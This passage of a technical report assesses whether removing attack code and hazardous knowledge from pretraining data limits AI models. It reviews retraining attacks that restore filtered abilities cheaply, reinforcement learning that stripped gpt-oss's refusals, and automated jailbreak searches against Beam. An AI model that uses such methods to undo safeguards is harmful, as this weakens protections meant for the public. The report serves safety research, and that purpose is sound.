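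The headline result is a "compute slowdown" of more than 7,000 times for token removal in the largest model, and of about 30 times for document filtering. The measure starts from the loss, the average penalty for wrong predictions. Rathi and Radford trained unfiltered models with different amounts of computing and plotted how the loss on medical text falls as computing grows. They then took a filtered model and used the plot to find how little computing an unfiltered model would need to do equally badly. If the filtered model used an amount C and the unfiltered one would need only C*, then

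slowdown = C ÷ C*.

In this experiment, the amount of training text grew in proportion to model size, so the computing grew with the square of the size. A slowdown of 30 therefore means that the 1.8-billion-weight model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million weights. A slowdown of 7,000 corresponds to an unfiltered model with only about 20 million weights. No model in the series was that small, so the 7,000 figure appears to depend on extending the plotted line beyond the data. The effect is clearly very large, but its exact size is less certain.

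The slowdown of 7,000 describes how poorly the model predicts medical text before anyone tries to restore the knowledge, not how much more computing an attacker would need to restore it.

Other tests also indicate that the loss of ability was real. On two medical licensing and entrance exams, the filtered models scored close to guessing. When the researchers asked common health questions, the token-filtered models gave correct answers far less often than the unfiltered one. The paper gives the difference as a factor of 10 in one place and up to 20 in another. Some answers were fluent but false, and others kept repeating the same word. Scores in unrelated subjects held steady, while biology scores fell slightly.

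Glarou and Jaggi repeated the comparison on models of up to about a billion weights, and their results make the advantage of token filtering look less clear. In the largest model, token filtering raised the penalty on correct answers by 3.04 in medicine and 1.01 in biology, compared with the earlier figures of 1.27 and 0.44 for document filtering. The damage to biology, the neighbouring subject, grew by about the same proportion as the damage to medicine, the target. However, they tested only one strength of each filter at that size, while Rathi and Radford tested a range.

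Glarou and Jaggi also used some of the removed documents during training. Once every 50 steps, they adjusted the weights to make the model slightly worse at predicting medical text. In the largest model, this raised the medical penalty by 4.09 and the biology penalty by only 0.59, a better trade-off than either filter achieved. The equivalent for hacking would be to make a model worse at predicting exploits while it learns ordinary programming. Nobody knows whether this would do as little damage to the model's programming ability.

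### Teaching a filtered model to refuse

A developer may want a model to decline dangerous questions as well as lack the answers. Earlier results on toxic text had left it unclear whether a model trained on filtered data could learn to decline them.

Rathi and Radford trained the 1.8-billion-parameter models to refuse health questions but answer ordinary requests. The model trained with token removal refused new health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model did, with no notable rise in refusals on other requests. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

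Their explanation is that a token-filtered model only has to distinguish familiar words from unfamiliar ones. In the same experiment, filtered models could separate medical text from other text nearly as well as the unfiltered model, but struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease.

That limit matters for security because an exploit consists largely of ordinary programming words, so a model trained without exploits might not register one as unfamiliar. Developers also most need to distinguish requests to attack a system from requests to defend one, and both kinds of request concern the same subject.

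### Filtering and model size

All the models in these experiments are small by current standards, so it matters whether filtering works better or worse for larger models. Rathi and Radford found that both kinds of filter became more effective as models got larger.

A study of very different models found a similar result. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models with 8 million to 3 billion weights on the sequences of building blocks that make up proteins, with and without viral proteins. One test asked the models to rank mutations by their effect and scored each ranking against laboratory results, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning none. From the smallest models to the largest, scores on viral proteins rose by 0.196 for the unfiltered models and 0.071 for the filtered ones.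 Scores on other proteins rose equally for both.

The filtered models improved with size, but more slowly than matching models trained on unfiltered data, because the remaining data contained less of what a larger model can learn about viruses.

Most of the average loss, however, came from one family, the retroviruses, where the unfiltered models were also strongest. In the family that includes influenza, filtering lowered the 3-billion-weight model's agreement with laboratory results by only 0.018. A developer who looked only at the average would conclude that the filter had worked, even though it had barely affected the model's performance on one of the viruses people worry about most. A filter for attack code could fail in the same way, for instance by suppressing knowledge of old malware while leaving the ability to exploit memory errors intact.

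The trend could also reverse, because larger models learn more from each example, and the few dangerous documents that slip through might eventually be enough to teach them the dangerous material. Rathi and Radford raise this possibility themselves and call for tests on models with more than 7 billion weights.

### The arithmetic for a billion files of code

The filter in the earlier example catches 95% of attack code and wrongly removes 1% of harmless files. If it were applied to a billion code files, 0.1% of which contained attack code, it would miss 50,000 attack files and remove 9.99 million harmless ones. Only about one in 11 of the deleted files would contain attack code.

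A second stage can change both numbers. Suppose a slower, more thorough classifier rechecks every file the first stage flags, and the developer deletes only the files that both stages reject. Suppose also that the second classifier recognises 98% of the attack files it checks and wrongly rejects 5% of the harmless ones. The 5% is higher than the first stage's 1% because the first stage has already cleared the harmless files that are easy to recognise.

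| Design | Attack files left in | Harmless files removed | Files the second classifier reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stage: 95% recall, 1% false positives | 50,000 | 9,990,000 | None |
| The same first stage, then the second classifier | 69,000 | 499,500 | 10,940,000 |
| Broader first stage (99% recall, 10% false positives), then the second classifier | 29,800 | 4,995,000 | 100,890,000 |

Adding the second classifier cuts the loss of harmless code by a factor of 20, but it lets more attack code through, because it clears some of the attack code that the first stage flagged and can't recover anything the first stage missed. The overall recall is the product of the two stages' recalls, here 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.931. To lose less harmless code and also catch more attack code than a single stage does, the developer has to make the first stage broader and run the second classifier on nine times as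 many files. O'Brien and colleagues used a broad first stage of this kind, a keyword list with high recall and poor precision.

These figures depend on the second classifier performing as well on real data as it did in testing, and Chen and colleagues found that it may not. They added Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a second stage because it had scored highest on their test documents. The two-stage filter did not lower the score on weapons questions and even raised it slightly, probably because real web pages differ from the test documents, which a model had written. A code classifier could easily have the same problem if its developer trained it on tidy, well-labelled exploits and then used it on messy public repositories.

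The files removed by mistake would probably also be mostly network tools, low-level system code and security tests, because those look most like attacks. Losing ten million files out of a billion (1%) would hardly affect a large model if the files were random. If they were mostly of these kinds, the model could lose much of what it might have learned about defence while its average coding score stayed the same.

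A filter that makes mistakes can leave attack files in the training data. Rathi and Radford tested the effect of more mistakes by deliberately flipping some of a filter's labels. Even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. They could compensate by lowering the filter's threshold to remove far more text, and larger models then learned much of the removed harmless material from the text that remained. But the more aggressive filters still made models somewhat worse at everything.

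### Confining a skill to parts that can be removed

Another approach is designed to tolerate labelling errors and tries to control where the model stores what it learns. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) set aside a small part of the network for the unwanted subject. When a training document is labelled as unwanted, only the weights in that part can change. When a document is labelled harmless, the model trains with that part switched off. Unlabelled documents train the whole network. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

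The method's main attraction is that it limits what the rest of the network learns from unwanted documents that nobody labelled, whereas with ordinary filtering the model trains on everything the filter misses. Once the reserved part has begun to specialise, unlabelled documents on the same subject mostly change the weights in that part. Shilov and colleagues measured this in a model with 64 million weights that learned from children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted skill. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved part, the model's Spanish was only as good as if it had trained normally on 965,000 tokens of Spanish, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount.

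They then tried to remove biology from a larger model, with 254 million weights, trained on English Wikipedia. They compared their method with a narrow filter, which removed only biology articles, and a broad one, which also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. At any level of general ability, their model was worse at biology than either filtered model. It also retained more knowledge of the neighbouring subjects than the broadly filtered model did, but training needed 5% to 6% more computing to reach the same general performance.

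Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several subjects. They added a small module to the network for each subject, and a developer can switch each module on or off separately. A single training run therefore produces many versions of the model. A company could serve the version with security knowledge to verified defenders and a version without it to everyone else, or publish only the weights without the security module. Filtering would require training a separate model for each version.

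With accurate labels, the modular models closely matched filtered ones. When the researchers hid half of the labels, filtering did much worse than the modular method. Scores are fractions of normal training, so a model that scores 0.85 predicts the text as well as an unfiltered model does 85% of the way through its training. On unwanted text, where lower is better, filtering scored 0.85 and the modular method 0.60. On general text, where higher is better, the modular method did slightly worse, scoring 0.96 compared with 0.99 for filtering.

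All of these methods rely on the unwanted skill being separable from the wanted ones. Spanish and English are easy to separate because they share little vocabulary. Roland and colleagues warn that it may be impossible to cleanly separate two abilities that overlap substantially, and exploitation and debugging may overlap that much.

### The missing experiment on attack code

Roland and colleagues also came closest to testing a cyber filter, since security was one of their four subjects. The others were virology, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. Their main models had 800 million weights, and a second series ranged from 50 million to 5 billion. In that series, the filter kept virology in the training data and removed the other three subjects. Larger filtered models fell further behind unfiltered models of the same size on the removed subjects,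 but matched them on general text. The two largest sizes had only one run each.

The security material consisted of research papers on security, cryptography, networking and operating systems, and made up 0.25% of the main models' training text. Another 15% was ordinary code in languages other than Lisp. This code was kept without any search for exploits. The main results measure how well a model predicts text, averaged across the missing subjects. A model could do badly on that measure because it has never read an academic paper on security, and still write exploits as well as a model trained on those papers.

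Searches of the research literature have found no public experiment that removed attack code from pretraining data, trained a model from scratch and compared it with one trained on the unfiltered data. The biology and medicine results show that filtering can work for specialised factual knowledge, but not how much it would reduce a model's hacking ability.

A small version of the experiment looks affordable. A team could train one small model on a code collection and another on the same collection with known exploits removed, then measure how well each predicts exploits that neither has seen, much as Rathi and Radford did with medical text. The comparison would show whether ordinary code alone teaches a model to predict attack code.

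Measuring the ability to carry out an attack would be much harder, because small models can't do it with or without filtering. Even the 32-billion-weight bug-repair models in the CyberGym comparison almost always failed. Training a model of that size on as much text as O'Brien and colleagues used would take nearly five times the computing of one of their runs, and the experiment needs at least two such models. At 6.9 billion weights, the filtered and unfiltered models would probably both fail almost every realistic task, so comparing their scores would not measure the filter's effect.

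## Experiments that tried to put the removed capability back

Filtering training data has an advantage over ordinary safety training only when someone modifies the model, and anyone can modify an open-weight model. One person who restores the missing ability can share the result, so the value of filtering an open-weight model's data depends on how much effort a capable attacker would need to undo the filtering, even if most users could never do so themselves.

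Researchers test whether an attacker could restore the missing ability. They train the filtered model on the kind of material its developer removed and check at intervals how much of the ability has returned. They measure the training in tokens or in steps. A step is one adjustment of the weights after the model processes a small batch of text. Many also compare the retrained model with one built the same way from unfiltered data. If the two perform equally well, the retraining has undone the filter's effect.

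### Retraining the biology models

O'Brien and colleagues retrained their models on the same 24,453 dual-use papers they had used to define what the filter should remove. Each run went through the papers twice, or about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. Two runs trained every weight, and two trained only a small set of added weights, which takes less memory. The filtered models substantially resisted regaining the removed capability throughout the retraining.

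The team estimated that filtering withstood more than ten times as much retraining as the best safeguards added after training. They mainly compared it with circuit breaking, which trains a finished model so that text on a forbidden subject disrupts its internal activity. In earlier studies, safeguards added after training had usually failed within a few dozen to a few hundred steps of retraining.

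The test ended at 10,000 steps, so it did not establish how many steps the models could withstand. Maiwald and colleagues read the result less favourably, describing 10,000 steps as roughly what it takes to recover the lost performance. Either way, the attack used little data compared with the 550 billion tokens the models had trained on, which is about 1,800 times as many. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone equipped to run 100 steps could run a few thousand more at little extra cost, and that a different attack might have worked better than theirs.

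They then repeated the training with harmless Wikipedia text in place of the biology papers. The filtered models' scores on dangerous biology did not change, while circuit breaking quickly wore off. Companies routinely fine-tune open models on their own documents, so if a safeguard wears off during such training, unguarded copies will spread without anyone intending it.

Harmless training can restore more of the capability when its subject is closer to virology than Wikipedia articles are. Maiwald and colleagues took a protein model trained without viral proteins and fine-tuned it only on laboratory results for other proteins. Its agreement with laboratory results on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63% of the gap with the unfiltered model before fine-tuning. The same training also improved the unfiltered model, leaving a gap of 0.091 between the two fine-tuned models.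 For a model trained without attack code, the closest equivalent would be more training in debugging and systems programming, which many users would want to give it.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried an attack that alters the model's internal activity while it answers, without changing its weights. The attack worked surprisingly well against filtered models on multiple-choice questions but failed on the completion version. They suspect the attack taught the models tricks for choosing between options. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it more resistant to this attack and to prompts containing worked examples, but improved its resistance to retraining only slightly, if at all.

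### What the retraining costs

O'Brien and colleagues report that their retraining attacks took about 17 hours on two H200s, a type of Nvidia data-centre chip. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the rental price of an H200 at $6.88 an hour in late November 2026, so the attack's 34 chip-hours would cost about $234.

Prices vary a lot between suppliers. A rental company's own page, Jarvislabs' *NVIDIA H200 GPU Price (October 2026)* (2026), lists $4.59 an hour, compared with $10.00 to $10.60 at the largest cloud companies. It is unclear whether the 17 hours cover one run or all four. Maiwald and colleagues assume they cover all four, and estimate that one run changing every weight would take about 10 chip-hours.

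| What the 17 hours cover | Chip-hours for one run | At $4.59 | At $6.88 | At $10.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 34 | $156 | $234 | $360 |
| All four runs | About 10 | $46 | $69 | $106 |

A rough count of the arithmetic favours the lower row. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, so one run needs

6 × 6.9 billion × 305 million ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations,

which an H200 can do in about ten hours at a third of its top speed. But the uncertainty hardly matters, because every figure in the table is within reach of an individual.

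Assembling the training material can cost much more than the $234. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, about 850 times as much. That comparison somewhat overstates the attacker's expense, because the $200,000 also paid for exam questions, which an attacker doesn't need. O'Brien and colleagues guess that a good training set could cost tens of thousands of dollars and take a lot of expert time. They add that dangerous material may be harder to assemble than WMDP's fairly harmless stand-in, and that nobody has worked out how the effort spent on a dataset relates to how well it works.

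Someone has to pay that cost only once. Researchers can apply to download the 24,453 papers as a ready-made collection, and the experiment's $234 figure depends on having it. An attacker facing a real filter would not have the developer's list of removed documents. O'Brien and colleagues withheld their list out of a similar concern.

Much of the difficulty of retraining a model on biology comes from needing experts to choose documents and check that they are correct. An attacker retraining a model on attack code needs experts less, because much of the material is public and a computer can test it. The attacker must still collect, sort and run the code, but much of that work is automatic.

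### Looking the answer up

An attacker may be able to supply the missing information in the prompt instead of retraining the model. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the summaries of biology papers. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert without the summary and trivial with it. The team asked each model the questions with and without the summaries.

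The filtered models did well when given the summary. They lacked the facts but could still use information they were given, and filtering had not trained them to avoid the subject. Circuit breaking was more effective as a safeguard here because it disrupts the model's handling of the subject wherever the information comes from. Models with both safeguards resisted answering even when the answer was provided.

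The combination of filtering and circuit breaking failed, as did every other defence the researchers tested, when they retrained a model and then gave it the summary. The retraining undid circuit breaking, which restored the model's ability to use the summary, and the summary supplied the facts that filtering had kept out.

O'Brien and colleagues offer the reassurance that a person with a search tool could find the same information without the model. This is reasonable for a factual question, but less so for an intrusion. A novice can already find a public exploit but may not know how to adapt it to a particular machine or what to do when it fails. If a model can look up the exploit, adapt it and work out what to do when it fails, it gives the novice more help than a search engine would.

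### What a count of steps measures

*Deep Ignorance* counts the retraining steps a model withstands and treats a high count as a sign that the knowledge is missing. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* challenges this inference because many different sets of weights can produce the same answers, and some are slower to retrain than others.

A model with a single number w shows how. Suppose that the program stores w as c × u, where c is fixed and training adjusts u. Let L be the penalty for wrong answers and η the size of each adjustment. Under the simplest training rule, one step changes u by −η × c × dL/dw. Because w is c times u, the change in w is

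Δw = −η × c² × dL/dw.

If c is 0.1, w moves only a hundredth as far as it would if the program stored it directly. The model gives the same answers as before but appears a hundred times more resistant to retraining. An attacker who noticed this could cancel the effect by making η a hundred times larger.

The paper reports that a change of this general kind, which alters how the weights represent the model and takes little compute, made O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model appear as resistant as their strongly filtered one. The unfiltered model was trained on all the dangerous papers, so its resistance can't have come from a lack of exposure to them. The paper also constructs an opposite example, a model whose weights are independent of the harmful data but which recovers the ability in a single step of training. It concludes that filtering may add little or no tamper resistance after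 accounting for this effect.

The objection seriously undermines the "more than ten times" figure, because O'Brien and colleagues report using only one step size and an attacker would try several. It does not undermine the findings that the filtered models scored much lower before anyone attacked them and that harmless training did not bring the knowledge back.

Rathi and Radford partly guarded against this in their experiment on medical knowledge. They fine-tuned each model on medical research papers, using the step size that let it catch up with the unfiltered model fastest. For comparison, they applied a safeguard called unlearning to an unfiltered model. Unlearning trains a finished model to replace its internal activity on medical text with something close to noise.

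At 1.8 billion weights, the unlearned model needed the fewest tokens to catch up. The model trained with document filtering needed only 1.5 times as many, the one trained with loss masking 3 times as many, and the one trained with token removal 13 times as many. Before retraining, the unlearned model was far worse at predicting medical text than any of the filtered models, but it made up most of the gap almost as soon as retraining began.

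The method most like O'Brien and colleagues' had only a slight advantage over unlearning in this test. The two studies differ in model size, in the safeguard they used for comparison, and in what they counted as recovery (answering questions in one, predicting text in the other), so the choice of step size may not explain why their results differ. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that deleting documents will always give a tenfold advantage. The 13-fold advantage of token removal is also far smaller than the 7,000-fold slowdown in that method's headline result.

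Glarou and Jaggi's method, which filters the data and also suppresses the subject during training, may be harder to undo than filtering alone. At a billion weights, their model needed more than 20 times as many tokens to match the unfiltered model as a model that had only been filtered. The objection about weights could apply especially strongly here, because the method deliberately pushes the weights away from anything useful for medicine. Some of the 20-fold increase may come from weights that respond slowly to ordinary fine-tuning, which a cleverer attacker might get around.

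### Recovery cost and model size

All of these language models are small, so it matters how the effort an attacker needs grows with model size. Maiwald and colleagues measured this in their protein models in a study published in October 2026. They retrained filtered models of five sizes on the viral proteins they had held back, until each matched the unfiltered model of the same size.

The researchers tested two abilities, predicting hidden parts of a protein's sequence and ranking mutations by their effect. The table gives the computing needed in exaFLOPs, each of which is a billion billion operations. The results are ranges because they tested the models only at intervals. The figures for sequence prediction are for viruses that infect bacteria and for unclassified viruses.

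| Model size (weights) | Predicting sequences | Ranking mutations |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | Under 0.04 | Under 0.15 |
| 150 million | 0.29 to 0.44 | Under 0.15 |
| 650 million | 4.1 to 4.6 | 0.6 to 1.2 |
| 3 billion | 14 to 24 | 4.8 to 7.1 |

The recovery that needed the most compute, 14 to 24 exaFLOPs, would take 12 to 20 hours on one H100, an older Nvidia chip. The researchers priced that at $47 to $79. At the late-November rate of $2.95 an hour given by EconoTimes, it would cost $35 to $59. By the count above, O'Brien and colleagues' attack on a language model needed about 13 exaFLOPs, so two very different experiments required similar amounts of compute.

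Larger models needed more retraining to regain the removed capability, because filtering had left them further behind unfiltered models of the same size. Maiwald and colleagues had expected them to need less, since larger models learned more from each retraining step. The team suggests that the amount of retraining required could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models.

The data allow only a crude estimate of how the cost of undoing the filter grows with model size. Between 150 million and 650 million weights, the computing needed to recover sequence prediction rose by a factor of about 9 to 16 for a model about four times as large. Between 650 million and 3 billion, it rose by a factor of 3 to 6 for a similar increase in size. If the cost grows in proportion to size from there, undoing the filter in a model with 300 billion weights would cost up to about $8,000. If it grows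 with the square of the size, it would cost up to about $800,000. A criminal group might pay $8,000 but would probably not pay $800,000. The experiment can't show which estimate is closer to the truth, because it used one training run per model and a kind of model that differs greatly from a language model.

Rathi and Radford's results appear to conflict with this trend. In their experiment, larger models needed less retraining as a share of their original training, whereas in the protein study they needed more. This may be partly because Rathi and Radford gave larger models more text to begin with, while Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same amount. A larger model in Rathi and Radford's experiment could therefore need more retraining in absolute terms but less as a share of its original training.

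The compute needed to restore the capability also depended on which viruses the attacker cared about, and the dangerous ones took less. In the model with 650 million weights, restoring performance on pathogens of particular concern took 1.2 to 1.7 exaFLOPs. Performance on influenza A and the other viruses that infect humans had recovered by the first check, at 0.6 exaFLOPs or less. Filtering had barely changed the influenza results.

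Retraining on viral proteins made the 650-million-weight model slightly worse on other proteins. Its penalty rose by 0.011 to 0.026 on non-viral proteins, compared with a fall of 0.36 to 0.44 on viral ones. That loss would matter little to an attacker who wanted the model only for its viral knowledge.

The estimates don't include finding the data, because most protein sequences are public. The team concludes that filtering is not a robust safeguard by itself and that developers may also need to control access to the models or to the dangerous data. UK AISI staff also worked on this study, so the institute's researchers have published evidence against filtering even though the institute is enthusiastic about it.

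### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI ran the best-known test of this kind for hacking in 2025, before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company tried to make the model as dangerous as it could. The researchers imagined an attacker with technical skill, good training software and more than a million dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

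The refusals were easy to remove. Another round of reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for complying, cut its refusal rate on unsafe requests to nearly zero, and the model kept its general ability.

The team trained the model to hack better using 264 capture-the-flag challenges, mostly from school and college competitions, and gave it a command line and a web browser. On a set of professional-level challenges kept for the final test, the trained model did slightly better than the original, but the difference was within the margin of error. On five simulated networks, every model they tested, including OpenAI's stronger hosted model o3, scored zero unless it received hints.

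The researchers also tried training gpt-oss on successful attempts by a more capable model and having it choose the best of several possible next moves, but neither method added more than four percentage points. They estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. That many attempts may be practical for someone searching source code in private, but would probably alert the defenders of a live system.

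Wallace and colleagues attribute the small gains to the model's general failings as an agent. It managed its time poorly, misused its tools and gave up on promising ideas too soon, even though it had already had extensive training against these failings. Losing its refusals did not help either, because it had never refused the cyber tests. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) records that the company's safety advisory group reviewed the work and concluded that, even after the experiment's training, the model did not reach "High" cyber capability, the level at which OpenAI considers that a model significantly increases existing risks of severe harm.

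The study provides little evidence about filtering attack code, because OpenAI's data filtering for gpt-oss concentrated on biology. It shows that in mid-2025 even a well-funded attacker could not easily give a model general competence it lacked. This is now less of an obstacle, because developers release open models, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, that already have that competence.

The biology half of the study did involve filtered data, because OpenAI had cut several of gpt-oss's biology datasets to about half their size. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose data had not been cut this way, and found no sign that gpt-oss was weaker at biology. The two models differ in other ways, so the comparison is loose. But if a model learns nearly as much from half a dataset as from all of it, removing only some of the attack code would achieve little.

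### A seven-person team's cyber training

In September 2026, an independent group of seven people reported much larger gains than OpenAI had managed. *Feyospace-v1* (Li, W and colleagues, 2026) describes how they trained three open-weight Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, to be better at security work. They trained the models on recorded attempts at coding and hacking tasks, keeping only those where a program had confirmed the result. The table shows how often each model reproduced a known flaw on the full CyberGym benchmark.

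| Starting model | Before | After | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 9.75% | 51.29% | 41.54 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 54.51% | 63.24% | 8.73 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 29.07% | 50.07% | 21.00 |

The models also improved by 6.7 to 13 points on three sets of capture-the-flag challenges. Some of the CyberGym gain could come from overlap, because the training tasks and the test both draw on past flaws in public software.

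No one has reported filtering attack code out of the training data for any of the three models. The experiment therefore shows how much hacking ability a small team can add to an ordinary open model, but gives only indirect evidence of how much it could restore to a filtered one. Two models of similar size scored 9.75% and 54.51% before the team trained them, and were only 12 points apart afterwards. If a developer kept an open model weak at hacking by leaving out practice tasks, a similar team could probably make up much of the difference.

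Fine-tuning a model for ordinary coding doesn't reliably have the same effect. Li and colleagues compared Qwen3.5-35B-A3B with two versions that other groups had tuned for coding. The original solved 19.68% of one set of capture-the-flag challenges, while one tuned version solved 23.40% and the other 4.79%. So fine-tuning a filtered model to write software could accidentally restore its hacking ability, but might not do so every time.

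Full exploitation was much harder to add than finding and triggering flaws. On ExploitBench, none of the three models ran arbitrary code or reached the stage before it. The team then trained a fourth model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, specifically on exploits. Its share of the benchmark's milestones rose from 12.96% to 19.05%, and it made partial progress on two flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, but it never gained full control. The team reports that early runs with a larger model of about 300 billion weights have produced some complete exploits, which it has not fully verified.

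The training material is uneven in the same way. Li and colleagues built 69,854 working practice environments from 343,214 public vulnerability records, each containing a flawed program and an automatic check. Most records could not be converted, often because the old version of the software was no longer online. For exploits, they have only 1,601 verified cases, about one for every 44 environments. Data for finding flaws is plentiful enough that removing it from pretraining would barely slow a determined group. Data for exploiting them is scarcer, so filtering it out would be harder to undo. That protection may shrink as models improve, because a model wrote the reference exploits for these cases.

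In the same tests, the unmodified open-weight models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 scored 80.6% and 82.9% on CyberGym, well above any model the seven-person team produced. An attacker with the hardware to run them could download either one instead of retraining a filtered model. For now, the team's smaller models would mainly help people who can't run the large ones.

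## What developers report about reducing cyber ability in released models

In 2026 two AI companies said that they had tried during training to limit the hacking ability of a model they released. The American company Reflection AI published the weights of Beam, its first open model, in October. In November it reported in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) that it had kept attack code out of the training data. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 as a hosted model in April, after experimenting during training with ways to reduce its cyber ability relative to its other abilities.

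These are working products, and Beam has about 70 times as many weights as the models O'Brien and colleagues trained. But neither company is known to have tested an otherwise identical model without the restriction, so outsiders can't directly observe its effect.

### What a score shows without an unfiltered twin

Suppose that a released model scores R on a hacking test, and that an unrestricted twin would have scored T. The restriction lowered the score by T − R. A developer without a twin can publish only R, usually next to the score O of some other model. The gap between those two scores is

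O − R = (O − T) + (T − R).

The first bracket covers every other difference between the two models, such as their size, general training data and amount of coding training. The published scores show only the total difference, not how much of it comes from the filter. If a rival model solves 31 of 50 challenges and the filtered model solves 23, the filter may have had no effect and the filtered model may just be weaker. Or the filter may have lowered the model's score by 12, in which case it would have solved 35 without the filter, four more than the rival.

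A developer's own previous model is a better comparison, because it probably shares more of its training with the new model. But new models usually improve on old ones, so an unchanged score could still mean that the new model has less cyber ability than it would otherwise have had.

The released model's score is still useful for judging marginal risk because it measures the ability users get on the day of release, whatever the cause. A high score can also disprove a claim that filtering removed an ability, but a low score can't show that filtering was the cause, because a model that is weak at everything would also score low.

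### What Reflection says it left out of Beam

Reflection's Beam has 501 billion weights and was pretrained on 23.8 trillion tokens, about 35% of them code. Reflection says it keeps material for conducting attacks out of its training data. Its examples are collections of exploits, malware source code and "operational tradecraft", which is close to this report's definition of attack code. It also says it trained the model to refuse harmful cyber requests.

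In the section on filtering pretraining data, Reflection gives a different list of what it removed: duplicates, personal data, and sexual or similarly unsuitable content. It says future filtering will include "tailored proactive detection for individual harms". Yet in the conclusion of the same chapter, Reflection credits "targeted pretraining filtering" for part of Beam's safety. In describing how it prepared its source code, the company lists filters for restrictive licences, oversized files, automatically generated code, copied libraries and blocks of encoded data, but mentions none for exploits or malware.

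The company does not explain how these passages fit together. The statement about attack code refers to training data in general, while the list of filters refers only to pretraining. The difference matters because a developer could leave attack code out of later training stages after the model has already learned from it in pretraining.

None of these passages gives the amount of attack code removed, the method used to find it, or the filter's recall and false positive rate. Reflection does give such figures for filters that target less sensitive content. Its filter for blank pages in scanned documents, for example, caught 96.5% of them and wrongly removed 0.06% of good pages.

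High recall is important with this much data. Beam's code collection contained 3.6 trillion distinct tokens. If 0.1% of them belonged to attack code, a filter with 95% recall would miss about 180 million tokens. Beam also trained on its code 2.3 times on average, so it would have trained on most of the missed material more than once.

Excluding exploits would still have left a lot of related material in Beam's training data. After pretraining, Reflection trained Beam on software engineering examples built from the issues, proposed changes and edit histories of real GitHub projects. Those histories presumably include patches for old security flaws.

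Beam then went through four weeks of large-scale reinforcement learning on nearly a million tasks. For the first 83% of the run, none of the tasks involved searching the web. The model's score on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, still rose from 50.1 to 57.9 between the 27% and 83% marks. Reflection cites this as evidence that skills transfer between domains. Hacking uses many of the same skills as coding and command-line work, so the model's hacking ability may also have improved through transfer, whatever the filter removed.

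### Beam's hacking scores

Reflection tested Beam and other open models on 50 capture-the-flag challenges from Irregular. Forty challenges test single skills, and ten require a long attack with several stages. Each model works alone at a command line and can run up to 1,000 commands to find each hidden string. Irregular keeps the challenges private, so a model can't have memorised the solutions.

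| Difficulty | Number of challenges | Solved by Beam | Results across all the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14 | 9 | Most models solved all or nearly all |
| Medium | 21 | About half | About half to two-thirds |
| Hard | 14 | The second-highest number | Between one and six each |
| Expert | 1 | 0 | One model solved it |

By these figures, Beam solved between 20 and 26. The two best models solved 31 each, and the weakest solved 6. Reflection says that Beam did better than every Western open model in the comparison but did not match the leading open models.

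That ranking could have arisen without a filter. Marshall (2026), in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*, notes that Beam also trails the top Chinese models on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a general test of command-line work. A model that is somewhat worse at ordinary command-line work would probably be somewhat worse at hacking too.

Beam failed five of the easy challenges, which most of its rivals solved, yet it came second on the hard ones. A filter could produce this pattern if it removed standard attack techniques but left the model's reasoning intact. Refusals on some of the easy challenges could also produce it, as could a quirk of the software that passes commands between the model and the test machine. Reflection used its own general-purpose software, which it had not tuned for security work, and says better software could raise the scores materially.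 Some of the pattern may also be chance, because there were so few challenges.

Irregular also ran its own evaluation of Beam. Beam's average success rate ranged from 43% to 60% across categories of single-skill tasks, but it completed none of the long attacks. According to Reflection, Irregular concluded that Beam could give skilled operators limited help with narrow tasks and, in the form tested, did not materially change the threat.

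The scores apply only to Beam in the form tested, which is an important limit for an open-weight model. Reflection recommends Beam as a starting point for fine-tuning, and its partners support further training. But the cyber section describes no attempt to train Beam to hack, a test that OpenAI ran on gpt-oss before releasing it. The scores therefore don't show how much further training it would take to make Beam dangerous.

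Another outside test gives more direct evidence of Beam's cyber knowledge. Gray Swan, an AI security testing company, gave an automated attacker up to 200 attempts to get a harmful answer in each of 100 cyber scenarios. An answer counted only if it contained usable details such as code, commands and parameters. Single attempts rarely worked, but Reflection acknowledges that a persistent search could still get a harmful answer in most scenarios across cyber and three other areas.

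This is evidence against a strong version of the filtering claim. A trick that gets past a model's refusals can only bring out what the model has learned or can work out, so Beam either learned a good deal of operational detail despite the exclusion or could reconstruct it from other material. But the test used only text, and an answer that satisfies a grader may not work against a real system.

Much of Beam's caution with cyber requests seems to come from refusal training. In Reflection's own test, Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful cyber requests, compared with 67.0% for Kimi K3 and 65.2% for GLM-5.3. The test doesn't measure how well the models could have answered.

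Reflection rates Beam's cyber risk as "Limited", which means the model doesn't materially expand the threat compared with similar open-weight models. The rating depends on what other models can already do, so Beam could have received it without any filtering.

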